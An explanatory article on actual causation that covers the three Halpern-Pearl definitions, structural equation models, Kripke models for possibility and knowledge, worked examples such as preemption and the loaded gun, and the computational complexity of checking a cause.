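# Actual causation in the Halpern-Pearl framework and its extension to possibility and knowledge

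## What are actual causes, structural equations and possible worlds?

Actual causation, which philosophers also call token causation, is the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about, such as a lit match and the forest fire that followed. Courts need the notion to decide who is liable for a loss, and programmers need it to make a machine explain why a device broke. Its best-known formal treatment comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They described a situation with variables and equations, and defined a cause by what happens to the solution of the equations when somebody changes a variable. They published the original definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and Halpern alone published a modified one in 2015. All three versions apply to a single, completely described situation. *Causal Kripke Models* (Ding, Manoorkar and colleagues,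 2023) extends them to sets of possible situations, so that a logic of causes can also deal with what might be the case and what somebody knows.

### Particular and general causes

Actual causation concerns particular events, as in "David got cancer last year because he smoked like a chimney for thirty years", while type causation concerns kinds of events, as in "Smoking causes lung cancer". Halpern (2015) used these examples to distinguish the two in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, and suggested that scientists perhaps care most about type causation. Claims of actual causation depend on how events in fact played out, and people usually make them afterwards. For example, it may be hard to predict whether Suzy will hit a window with a rock, but once the glass is on the floor, it is easy to see that her throw broke it.

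A particular causal claim can be true when the matching general claim is false, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) repeats a story about a golfer whose ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, although hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, but nobody has died of it because nobody has drunk that much. Philosophers have long disagreed about which kind of claim is more basic. David Lewis took general claims to be generalisations about particular cases, while Hume and Mill started from general regularities and derived the particular cases from them. Ellery Eells thought neither was more fundamental and analysed each separately.

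*Causes and Explanations*, the paper that introduced Halpern and Pearl's original definition (cited here in a copy dated 2013), takes general causal knowledge for granted, such as that lightning can start forest fires. It uses that knowledge to answer questions about single events, such as whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000. Halpern and Pearl expected the objection that this is circular, since the models already contain causal relations, and replied that they were not trying to reduce causation to something noncausal. The reply is fair, but it means the theory cannot persuade someone who doubts that there are causal relations at all. *From Type to Token* (2026), which calls for a theory built up from concrete individuals, classes the framework as type-level at its base.

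### The but-for test

Under the law's simple test for actual causes, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Hume stated a version of this idea in 1748, alongside a quite different definition based on regularities, but never developed it. Lewis built a full theory on it in 1973.

The test counts even background conditions and remote events as causes. Without oxygen there would have been no forest fire, and without the Big Bang there would have been no forest, so both pass. Lewis accepted this because he held that every event has a great many causes, most of them not worth mentioning in a given conversation.

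The but-for test's serious problem is that it misses some causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Had Suzy not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so the shattering does not depend on her throw. It does not depend on Billy's throw either, so by the but-for test neither throw was a cause. Nearly everyone who considers the case judges that Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's was not. Beckers and Vennekens are rare dissenters who deny that the first arrival is a cause in such cases. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, notes that this defect in the test has been common knowledge since at least 1925.

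One quick repair is to describe the effect more precisely. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered slightly later, so this particular shattering would not have occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis rejected this repair because it counts too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner changes the time and manner of his death, and so counts as a cause of it.

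Lewis's own repair used chains of dependence, so that c causes e if a series of events leads from c to e, each depending on the one before. This handles an easier case in which Billy holds on to his rock and would throw it only if Suzy did not throw hers. Once Suzy's rock is in the air, Billy will not throw, so the breakage depends on the flying rock, and the flying rock depends on her throw. The repair fails when both rocks are on their way to the bottle, because if Suzy's rock were removed at any point in its flight, Billy's would still break the bottle.

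Halpern and Pearl instead kept the but-for test and allowed other variables to be held at chosen values during the test. This required an exact account of what it means to hold a variable at a value.

### Causal models

A causal model M is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists the variables and the values each can take. It divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values the model determines. F contains one function, called a structural equation, for each endogenous variable. The function gives that variable's value from the values of all the other variables.

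The equals sign in a structural equation has a direction. Halpern and Pearl compared it to an assignment in a programming language, so X = Y + Z does not imply that Z = X − Y is also one of the model's equations. For example, if the window's state depends on whether Suzy throws a rock, replacing the broken pane does not change whether she threw it.

For simplicity, Halpern and Pearl considered only acyclic models, in which the endogenous variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. With cycles, the equations can have more than one solution. For example, if Y = X + Z, X = Y − Z and Z = 10, then every pair with Y = X + 10 is a solution, such as X = 0, Y = 10 or X = 1, Y = 11. They thought the restriction excluded little, since a modeller can always order the variables by assigning them times. In an acyclic model, the values of the exogenous variables, which they called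 a context and wrote u, determine the values of all the other variables. A causal setting (M, u) is a model M together with a context u.

The story in which Billy waits makes a convenient example. Hitchcock models it with three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and WB (the window breaks), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let an exogenous variable U stand for whatever decides whether Suzy throws. The equations are

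- ST = U
- BT = 1 − ST
- WB = max(ST, BT)

In the context U = 1, Suzy throws, so ST = 1. Then BT = 0, and WB is the larger of the two values, 1, so the window breaks. In the context U = 0, Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and the window also breaks.

An intervention, written [BT←0], strikes out the equation for BT and puts BT = 0 in its place, leaving the other equations alone. Solving again with U = 1 gives ST = 1, BT = 0, WB = 1, exactly as before, because Billy was not going to throw anyway. With U = 0 the result differs: ST = 0, BT = 0, and now WB = 0. Here are these solutions with three more:

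| Context | Intervention | ST | BT | WB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U = 1 | [BT←0] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 0 | [BT←0] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U = 1 | [BT←1] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U = 1 | [ST←0] | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U = 1 | [ST←0, BT←0] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for [BT←1] shows how an intervention differs from an observation. Someone who saw Billy throw would infer that Suzy had not. But jerking Billy's arm so that the rock flies gives no information about Suzy. She also throws in the solution, because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it.

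The last two rows bear on whether Suzy's throw caused the window to break. Setting ST to 0 leaves the window broken, so the calculation also shows that her throw fails the but-for test. But if BT is frozen at its actual value, with Billy not throwing, the window survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw does make a difference. The three Halpern-Pearl definitions differ over which variables a modeller may freeze, and at what values.

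Holding a variable at its actual value never changes the value of any other variable, but it can change what would have happened if another variable had been different. For example, the window would still have broken without Suzy's throw if BT were free to vary, but not if BT were held at 0.

All this assumes that one can override a single equation without changing the others, a property philosophers call modularity. Cartwright has criticised this requirement, and Hausman and Woodward have defended it.

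### Truth in one model and one context

Halpern and Pearl wrote claims about interventions in a small formal language. A primitive event has the form X = x, for an endogenous variable X. Let φ be any combination of primitive events built with "not", "and" and "or". The formula [Y←y]φ then means that φ would hold if Y were set to y, and Y may be several variables at once. It is true in (M, u) exactly when φ holds in the solution, in context u, of the altered model in which Y = y has replaced Y's own equation. With no intervention at all, φ is true when it holds in the ordinary solution. The symbol ⊨ abbreviates "makes true", so that for the window model

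(M, U = 1) ⊨ [BT←0](WB = 1), whereas (M, U = 0) ⊨ [BT←0](WB = 0).

Formally, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) when X = x and φ are both true there and [X←x′]¬φ is also true there for some other value x′.

The two lines about the window also show that a formula has no truth value by itself, since whether the window would have broken without Billy's throw depends on the context. What counts as a cause also depends on the model. Oxygen is a cause of the forest fire if the modeller gives it its own endogenous variable, but not if she leaves it in the background. Lewis's account in terms of chains of dependence is also sensitive to the choice of variables. In the three-variable window model, it wrongly denies that Suzy's throw caused the window to break, because no chain links ST = 1 to WB = 1. The only possible intermediate event is Billy's not throwing, and the window would still have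 broken if he had thrown. Adding a variable for Suzy's rock in flight, between her throw and the breakage, supplies the missing chain.

Halpern and Pearl called this relativity "a feature of our model, not a bug". They argued that it rightly makes the dispute one about which model represents the world better, which is also what people argue about informally and in court. They have a point, since two people who disagree about a cause often turn out to disagree about what to leave in the background. But it also means that there is no verdict until somebody has chosen the variables, and Halpern doubted that any model was simply the right one. Once the model and context are fixed, though, "All the relevant events are known", as Halpern and Pearl put it, and the only task left is to pick out the causes among them.

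### Possible worlds

Uncertainty has a separate formal tradition, modal logic, which deals with words such as "necessarily", "possibly" and "knows". Its basic device is the possible world, one complete way that things might be. A Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke, has three ingredients: a set W of worlds, an accessibility relation R between worlds, and a valuation, which settles which basic statements are true at each world. If wRv holds, then v counts as possible from the point of view of w. Two operators use the relation:

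- □A ("box A") is true at w when A is true at every world accessible from w.
- ◇A ("diamond A") is true at w when A is true at some world accessible from w. It amounts to ¬□¬A.

Suppose Nora works in a basement with one frosted window. She can tell a grey sky from sunshine but can't see or hear rain. We can model this with three worlds. It is grey and raining at w₁, grey and dry at w₂, and sunny and dry at w₃. Let the accessibility relation R connect two worlds whenever Nora could not tell them apart. Then w₁ and w₂ are accessible from each other, each world is accessible from itself, and there are no other links.

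Suppose w₂ is the actual world. The sky is grey at both w₁ and w₂, so □grey is true at w₂ and Nora knows that it is grey. The statement ◇rain is also true at w₂, even though it is dry there, because it rains at w₁. For the same reason, □dry is false at w₂, so Nora could correctly guess that it is dry but does not know it. Boxes and diamonds can also be combined. Since ◇rain is true at both worlds, □◇rain is true at w₂, which means Nora knows that she cannot rule out rain.

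These two clauses describe knowledge only because of how R was chosen, and different choices of R obey different laws. If □ stands for knowledge, R must be reflexive, meaning that every world is accessible from itself, because nobody can know what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes a widespread view on which R is also symmetric and transitive, as it is for Nora, since "cannot be told apart from" seems to hold in both directions and to carry over from one world to the next. On this view, anyone who does not know something knows that she does not know it, which is a lot to ask of people. The lecture notes *Logic 2* argue against symmetry with the case of a brain in a vat. If we know that we have hands, we can rule out a world in which we are handless brains having the same experiences, but the brain in that world cannot rule out ours. If □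 stands for belief, R need not even be reflexive, because people believe falsehoods, and the actual world may then not be among the worlds that fit what they believe.

If □ stands for necessity and ◇ for possibility, a world is accessible under R if it is possible given the facts, whatever anyone knows. Suppose the weather could have turned out in any of the three ways, so that every world is accessible from every other. Then ◇sunny becomes true at w₂, although Nora knows that the sun is not out. Everyday talk of necessity usually involves a narrower relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* gives the example of someone who says it is necessary to pay the bills and is considering only the worlds in which he avoids the penalties.

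For future options, R runs from earlier to later. If w₂ now stands for this morning, and w₁ and w₃ for two ways the afternoon may go, arrows lead from w₂ to the other two and none leads back. Both ◇rain and ◇sunny are true this morning. Reflexivity fails, as it should, since what will always be true need not be true yet. Symmetry fails too. No world is accessible from w₁, so every □ statement is vacuously true there, including both □grey and □¬grey, and no ◇ statement is true. Logicians who want to avoid this require R to be serial, meaning that at least one world is accessible from every world.

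The worlds in a Kripke model differ from those in Lewis's theory of causation. Lewis ranked worlds by their similarity to the actual one and counted "if A had happened, C would have happened" as true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. A causal model uses equations instead of this ranking, and an intervention yields the counterfactual situation directly. A Kripke model has neither a ranking nor equations, so it specifies which facts hold at which worlds but gives no way to work out what an intervention would change.

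### Possibilities and knowledge as causes

A causal setting determines what would have happened in a single situation whose facts are all given. A Kripke model represents what might be so or what Nora knows, but not which facts depend on which. Ordinary causal claims often need both. Ding and colleagues give the example of Alice, who packs an umbrella for London because it may rain there. If London stays dry, the variable for rain has the value 0 in the actual context, and an event that didn't happen cannot be an actual cause under any of the three definitions. Alice seems to have packed the umbrella because rain was possible, which was true whether or not any fell.

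In their police example, John is a fugitive in Amsterdam with a train ticket to Brussels. He learns that Inspector Bob has gone to Brussels to wait for him, so he stays in Amsterdam, where Inspector Alice catches him. Although Bob was in the wrong city, John's belief about where Bob was seems to be part of why Alice could make the arrest.

A modeller can add an endogenous variable for what Alice expects or what John believes and find that it is a cause, without any new machinery. But that variable has a single value with no inner structure, and some cases depend on the possibilities behind a belief. In another example from Ding and colleagues, a traveller reaches a marker which shows that she is at B, C or D, but not which. Her village lies east of all three, so she walks east. She is in fact at B, yet the position of the village relative to C and D seems to be part of the cause of her choice.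 A variable for "she thinks that east is right" would represent her conclusion but not the three possibilities behind it. To test which of them mattered, a model has to contain the situations she cannot rule out, together with equations by which the facts in one situation can affect what she does in another.

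## What do the three Halpern-Pearl definitions say?

All three definitions use conditions called AC1, AC2 and AC3 to state when an event X = x was an actual cause of an outcome φ in a causal setting (M, u). AC1 and AC3 have the same wording in every version. AC2 is the but-for test with some other variables held at chosen values, and it went through three versions in fifteen years.

### The two simple conditions

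AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ

The symbol ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", so AC1 requires only that the candidate cause and the outcome both happened. X can be one endogenous variable or several, and if there are several, the cause consists of several events together. The outcome can be any combination of events built with "and", "or" and "not", but a cause cannot contain an "or". Halpern and Pearl reasoned that once all the facts are known, "A or B caused the fire" can only mean that A caused it or that B did.

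AC3: no smaller selection of the events in X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2

AC3 removes irrelevant events from a cause. If dropping a lit match passes the test for causing a fire, then so does dropping a lit match and sneezing, and AC3 removes the sneeze. When a cause does need several events, Halpern called each of them part of a cause. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Mark Hopkins, proved that under the original definition every cause in a model with finitely many variables is a single event.

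### The but-for test under a contingency

For the original version of AC2, the modeller divides the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. Informally, Halpern and Pearl thought of Z as the process through which X brought about φ, and of W as everything off to one side. The modeller then looks for an alternative value x′ for X and some values w′ for W such that

AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w′]¬φ

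AC2(a) requires that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and W had been w′. The values w′ are the contingency, and in the original definition they can differ from W's actual values. If W is empty, AC2(a) is the but-for test, so every but-for cause satisfies it.

In the story in which Billy waits, for example, Suzy's throw passes AC2(a) with W = {BT} and w′ = 0.

A contingency can only be a setting of variables. The philosopher Stephen Yablo developed a similar theory in which we can hold any feature of the situation fixed, but he showed that everything then depends on everything else. Suppose that it rained in Paris and a bank failed in Tokyo. If we hold fixed the fact that either both happened or neither did, the bank would not have failed had Paris stayed dry. Yablo therefore required the fixed feature to be natural, but Halpern and Pearl did not see how to make that requirement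 formal.

### Two rocks in the air

The case in which both children throw shows why AC2(a) is still too generous. The obvious model has three variables, ST and BT for the two throws and BS for the bottle shattering, with BS = ST ∨ BT. No definition could identify Suzy's throw alone as the cause in this model, because swapping the children leaves the model unchanged. The same model would also fit a story in which both rocks land at once, where it seems right to call both throws causes.

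Halpern and Pearl therefore added SH, for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, and BH, for Billy's rock hitting the bottle while it is intact. The context makes both children throw, and the other equations are

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

They drew the general conclusion that a model can show which of two possible causes was the actual one only if some variable would have had a different value had it been the other. Lawyers look for the same sort of evidence, such as which side of the body the fatal bullet entered.

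Billy throws in every relevant solution except the two with [BT←0], so adding [BT←1] to any of the others would change nothing.

| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [ST←0] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [BT←0] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [ST←0, BT←0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [ST←0, BH←0] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [ST←0, SH←1, BH←0] | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

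Neither throw is a but-for cause, since the bottle shatters under [ST←0] and under [BT←0]. Suzy's throw passes AC2(a) with W = {BT} and w′ = 0, because the bottle stays whole under [ST←0, BT←0]. Unfortunately, Billy's throw passes for the same reason, with W = {ST} and w′ = 0, so AC1, AC2(a) and AC3 alone would make both throws causes.

The original definition rules out Billy's throw as a cause with a sufficiency condition, the second half of AC2. We write z* for the actual values of the variables in Z.

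AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W←w′, Z′←z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z

The modeller keeps the candidate cause at its actual value, imposes the contingency and checks that φ still holds, including when any of the variables in Z are reset to their actual values. This test is meant to rule out contingencies that interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome.

Suzy's throw passes this test. When ST = 1 and BT = 0, her rock hits, Billy's does not, and the bottle shatters. SH, BH and BS then already have their actual values, so restoring any of them changes nothing. Her throw is therefore a cause under the original definition. Halpern called the triple ({BT}, 0, 0), which lists the variables in the contingency, their values in it, and the alternative value of the cause, a witness to this.

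For Billy, let W = {ST} and w′ = 0. With BT = 1 and Suzy not throwing, his rock hits and the bottle shatters, as AC2(b) requires. But the bottle must also shatter when BH is returned to its actual value, which is 0 because his rock did not hit. The row for [ST←0, BH←0] shows that the bottle survives, so AC2(b) fails.

The words "every subset" are needed to rule out Billy's throw. If the modeller returned both SH and BH to their actual values, the bottle would shatter again, as in the last row, and his throw would pass. It fails because the bottle does not shatter when BH alone is restored.

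That rules out one contingency, and Halpern left the rest to the reader. They can all be ruled out together:

- BS has to be in Z. If the contingency fixed BS, it would have the same value in AC2(a), which needs it to be 0, and in AC2(b), which needs it to be 1.
- BH has to be in Z too. Billy's throw affects the bottle only through BH, so if the contingency fixed BH, his throw could make no difference.
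- Since BH is in Z, AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even with BH back at 0. But AC2(a) can hold only if SH = 0 under the contingency, and nothing Billy does changes SH. With SH and BH both at 0, the bottle survives his throw.

One might object that the variables SH and BH build in the answer, since the broken bottle, not Suzy's hit as such, keeps Billy's rock from hitting. Halpern and Pearl answered with a model in which no variable records whose rock broke the bottle. Suzy throws at time t₁, Billy throws at t₂, and someone finds the broken bottle at t₃. Let Hᵢ mean that a rock hits the bottle at tᵢ, and BSᵢ that the bottle is in pieces by then. The equations are H₁ = ST, BS₁ = H₁, H₂ = BT ∧ ¬BS₁ and BS₂ = BS₁ ∨ H₂, and since nobody throws at t₃, BS₃ = BS₂. In fact H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 0. Suzy's throw is a cause of BS₃ = 1 by the same contingency as before, BT = 0. Billy's throw can matter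 only if BS₁ = 0, but then returning H₂ to its actual value, 0, leaves the bottle whole, so his throw is not a cause.

This seems a good answer to the objection, since the equations encode little more than the fact that a rock cannot hit a bottle that is already broken. It also shows that the verdict does not depend on Suzy's throw making the bottle break sooner. If she had never thrown, the bottle would still have been broken at t₃.

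### The loaded gun

In 2003 Hopkins and Pearl published a counterexample to the original definition. In it, a prisoner dies if B shoots him with a gun that A has loaded, or if C shoots him. If A, B and C also stand for the three people's actions and D for the death, then D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1.

C's shot is a but-for cause. A's loading the gun plainly had nothing to do with the death, because nobody fired that gun. But the original definition makes it a cause. Take W = {B, C}, and let the contingency be that B shoots and C does not:

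| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contingency, A does not load | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contingency, A loads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only C's half of the contingency, A loads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row gives AC2(a) and the third gives AC2(b). Returning members of Z to their actual values changes nothing, since Z contains only A and D, which are both already 1.

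The contingency replaces the shot that killed the prisoner with one that nobody fired. The updated definition of 2005 catches this by requiring the outcome to survive every partial version of the contingency as well:

AC2(bᵘ): (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W′←w′, Z′←z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

Now let W′ contain only C. With A = 1, C = 0, and B left to its own equation, B does not shoot and the prisoner lives, as the last row of the table shows. This violates AC2(bᵘ). No other contingency works. AC2(a) requires C = 0, since otherwise the prisoner dies whatever A does, and once C is 0, A's loading the gun can kill the prisoner only if B shoots.

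Suzy's throw is still a cause under the updated definition, with the same witness. Her contingency involves only BT, so the only new case to check is the one with no contingency, which is the actual situation, where the bottle shatters. Billy's throw is still ruled out because AC2(bᵘ) includes all the checks in AC2(b).

Hitchcock suggested that the repair was unnecessary because the loaded gun is another case of preemption and its model lacks a variable, just as the three-variable model of the rocks did. Let F mean that B's gun goes off, with F = A ∧ B and D = F ∨ C. If F is in W, its value is fixed and loading the gun makes no difference to D. If F is in Z, the original AC2(b) requires the prisoner to die even when F is returned to its actual value, 0. He does not, because AC2(a) has already forced C to be 0. So in this model, loading the gun is not a cause even under the 2001 definition.

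Hitchcock is right about this. Still, a definition that also gives the right answer in the plain model requires less of the modeller, who may not know in advance which variable she needs. Halpern faced the same choice again when critics found counterexamples to the updated definition. Adding variables could resolve many of them, but he did not always find that satisfactory.

Hopkins and Pearl, in *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, thought the problem was in the language of structural equations itself. Their example has the same equation as the loaded gun. Two assassins each fire a fatal shot, and a bystander could have stepped in front of one bullet but didn't. Swapping that assassin's shot with the bystander's inaction leaves the model unchanged, so under any definition that uses only the equations, either both are causes or neither is.

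### Freezing only what happened

Halpern's modified definition starts from how people argue about the rocks. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, they point out that her rock hit it and that Billy's did not. They appeal to what actually happened and have no need to imagine that Billy never threw. So Halpern let the modeller hold variables at their actual values, w*, and at no others:

AC2(aᵐ): (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w*]¬φ for some set W of endogenous variables and some x′

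That is the whole of AC2 in the modified version, which has no counterpart to AC2(b) or AC2(bᵘ). It needs none because those checks could not fail. Each would set X, some variables in W and some variables in Z to their actual values, then test whether φ holds. Setting variables to the values they already have leaves the actual solution unchanged, and φ holds in that solution by AC1. The original and updated definitions need a sufficiency condition only because they let the modeller set variables to values other than their actual ones.

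This saves many checks even in a small model. Testing Suzy's throw with W = {BT} requires sixteen checks of AC2(b), one for each subset of the four variables in Z, and AC2(bᵘ) requires thirty-two. Most of these are trivial, but a program must either run them or establish that it can skip them.

Under the modified definition, we cannot use the contingency BT = 0, because Billy did throw. We can instead freeze BH at its actual value, 0. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit, the bottle would have survived (see the row for [ST←0, BH←0]). The witness is ({BH}, 0, 0), which also works for the original and updated definitions.

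Billy's throw alone is not a cause, because whatever we freeze, SH stays at 1 when BT changes to 0, and the bottle still shatters. His throw is not part of a larger cause either. If changing a set of variables that includes BT prevents the shattering, changing the others alone also prevents it, as long as BH stays frozen at 0, so AC3 rules out the larger set.

The situation in which Suzy doesn't throw and BH is 0 is odd, because Billy's perfectly aimed rock flies towards an intact bottle and somehow fails to hit it. Hitchcock, who analysed the case in the same way, noted that the philosopher Ned Hall had criticised this treatment. All three definitions rely on this situation, but at different points. Under the original and updated definitions, supposing that Billy did not throw is enough to show that Suzy's throw was a cause, but excluding Billy's throw requires the odd situation. The modified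 definition excludes Billy's throw without it, but can count Suzy's throw as a cause only if the modeller accepts it. Anyone who thinks that an intervention may override any single equation should accept the situation for both purposes, since a gust of wind could blow Billy's rock off course.

The modified definition does not count A's loading of the gun as a cause of the prisoner's death. It lets us freeze variables only at their actual values, and B did not shoot, so we cannot suppose that he did. If A had not loaded the gun, C's shot would still have killed the prisoner, whichever variables we freeze. A's loading also cannot be part of a joint cause with C's shot, because C's shot is a cause by itself and AC3 requires causes to be minimal.

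The modified definition has a drawback when two causes act together. If BS = ST ∨ BT is now read as a story in which both rocks land at once, Suzy's throw is a cause under the original and updated definitions, with the contingency that Billy does not throw. Under the modified definition it isn't, because the only other relevant variable, BT, can be frozen only at 1, and then the bottle shatters even if Suzy doesn't throw. Changing both throws saves the bottle but changing only one does not, so ST = 1 ∧ BT = 1 is a cause and each throw is part of a cause. Halpern remarked that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in his sense.

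Halpern and Pearl had already considered this restriction in a preprint they circulated in November 2000. They observed that freezing variables at their actual values satisfies AC2(b) automatically, but they decided against limiting the definition in this way because it would miss some genuine causes. Their example was two arsonists who each drop a match that would have burned down the whole forest, which has the same structure as the two rocks landing together. The restriction makes the 2015 version simpler, and it became acceptable once Halpern was willing to say "part of a cause" in cases like this one.

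### Lewis's counterfactuals and Pearl's causal beam

AC2(a) relaxes Lewis's counterfactual account of causation by requiring only that the outcome depend on the cause under some contingency. Halpern and Pearl knew of no obvious precedent for AC2(b). The contingencies come from Pearl, who defined actual causes in a 1998 report using a construction called a causal beam, which he revised in his 2000 book *Causality*. Pearl called X = x an actual cause if the outcome depends on X while the other variables keep their actual values, and a contributory cause if the dependence appears only when some of them take other values.

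The beam also had a much stronger sufficiency condition, under which the cause must guarantee the outcome whatever values the variables in W take:

AC2(c): (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W←w″]φ for every setting w″ of W

Halpern and Pearl thought this was too strong and gave an example. Suppose either of the two arsonists could have felt guilty and called the fire brigade, which would have saved the forest, but neither did. Dropping a match no longer guarantees the fire, since the other arsonist might have called. By this standard, neither match on its own would be a cause, merely because the model includes the possibility of a call that nobody made.

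A simple vote shows another weakness of the causal beam definition. Two people vote for a measure that needs one vote to pass. A machine counts the votes, so M = V₁ + V₂, and the measure passes if M is at least 1. Under that definition, nothing caused the measure to pass, because removing one vote changes the machine's count from 2 to 1, even though the measure still passes. Each vote is a cause under the original definition, because AC2(b) lets variables in Z change as long as the outcome stays the same.

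Freezing variables at their actual values also had a precedent outside Pearl's work. In 2001 Hitchcock defined a cause by following one causal path from X to the outcome and freezing everything off that path. Halpern thought this was perhaps the closest definition to his own modified one, but found that considering a single path can miss even a but-for cause. Suppose a signal sets off two alarms, either of which would wake a guard. Without the signal he sleeps on, so the signal is a but-for cause of his waking. But if we follow the path through one alarm and keep the other frozen at ringing, he wakes with or without the signal.

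The 2001 and 2005 definitions dropped Pearl's distinction between actual and contributory causes. The 2015 definition restored something like it, under which some of what Pearl would have called contributory causes became parts of causes.

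## Where do the three definitions disagree, and which verdicts hold up?

All three definitions count every but-for cause as a cause, because a but-for cause satisfies AC2 without any contingency. Halpern thought but-for causes were arguably the most common kind, so the choice of definition often makes no difference. The definitions can disagree about an event only if the outcome would have happened without it.

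### Why the modified definition is the strictest

Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause by itself under the original and updated definitions. His proof turns the other parts of the cause into a contingency.

Suppose X₁ = x₁ and X₂ = x₂ together cause φ under the modified definition. Then φ fails when both variables take other values, x₁′ and x₂′, while the variables in some set W are held at their actual values. To show that X₁ = x₁ is a cause under the older definitions, let the contingency be X₂ = x₂′ together with W at its actual values. AC2(a) holds because changing X₁ to x₁′ under this contingency makes φ fail.

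It remains to show that with X₁ back at x₁, φ holds under the contingency, under every partial version of it, and with any of the other variables reset to their actual values. Suppose φ failed in one of these cases. X₂ is the only variable that could have a non-actual setting, so changing X₂ alone, with some other variables frozen at their actual values, would prevent φ. X₂ = x₂ would then be a cause by itself under the modified definition, and AC3 would rule out the pair, contradicting the assumption that it was a cause. The same argument works for causes with more than two parts.

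Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality* similarly shows that any part of a cause under the updated definition is a cause under the original one. So if we count parts of causes, the original definition gives the most causes and the modified definition the fewest. The loaded gun example shows that the original and updated definitions differ, and the cases below show that the updated and modified ones do too.

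The form of the answer can differ even when the events are the same. In one example, an arsonist drops a lit match (MD = 1), lightning strikes a tree (L = 1), and the forest burns down (FF = 1). In one version, the fire needs both the match and the lightning, so FF = L ∧ MD. In the other, either is enough, so FF = L ∨ MD.

| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original and updated | L = 1 is a cause, and so is MD = 1 | L = 1 is a cause, and so is MD = 1 |
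| Modified | L = 1 is a cause, and so is MD = 1 | the only cause is L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 |

When both are needed, each is a but-for cause. When either is enough, the equation is the same as for two rocks that land together, so the verdicts are the same.

The older definitions therefore give the same list of causes for two different fires, while the modified one distinguishes them. Halpern counted this in favour of the modified definition, but he also saw some merit in simply calling the lightning a cause, as most people would. Matching ordinary speech here under the modified definition requires reading "part of a cause" as "cause", which creates problems in other cases.

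### How hard it is to check a cause

Checking a cause is also cheaper under the modified definition. Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no questions by how hard they are for a computer as the input grows. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. Four classes matter here:

- NP contains the questions for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Halpern showed that checking whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. The proof to verify is a list of variables to freeze and another value for the event.
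- D₁ contains questions that combine an NP question with one for which a computer can quickly verify a proof that the answer is no. An example is whether the largest group of mutual friends at a party has exactly ten members, which requires that there be a group of ten and no group of eleven. Checking a cause of any size under the modified definition is D₁-complete, because AC3 adds the requirement that no smaller selection of events will do.
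- Σ₂ contains questions about whether some choice passes every one of a possibly enormous number of tests. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that checking a cause under the original definition is Σ₂-complete. The choice is the contingency, and the tests are all the ways of resetting variables in AC2(b).
- D₂ combines a Σ₂ question with one of the opposite kind, which asks whether every choice fails some test. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler, Halpern and Ivrii showed that checking a cause under the updated definition is D₂-complete.

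The original definition avoids the second half of D₂ because its causes are always single events, so AC3 holds trivially. Halpern and Pearl claimed in 2005 that causes under the updated definition are also always single events. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) showed that they are not.

A short proof of the NP result shows why freezing variables makes the problem hard. For any logical formula ψ built from the variables X₁ to Xₙ, we can construct a model in which X₀ = U, every other Xᵢ copies X₀, and Y = X₀ ∧ ψ. If U = 0, all the variables are 0. To test whether X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1, which also sets X₁ to Xₙ to 1, except for those we freeze at 0. Choosing what to freeze therefore amounts to choosing which variables in ψ are true. X₀ = 0 is a cause exactly when some choice makes ψ true, and nobody knows a quick general method for deciding whether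 such a choice exists.

These results concern the worst case, and checking can be much easier in restricted models. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, studied the diagrams engineers use to trace a system's failure back to the failures of its components. These diagrams contain "and" gates and "or" gates but no "not" gates. They showed that checking causes in them takes polynomial time under the modified definition, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the diagram's size, but is still NP-complete under the original and updated definitions.

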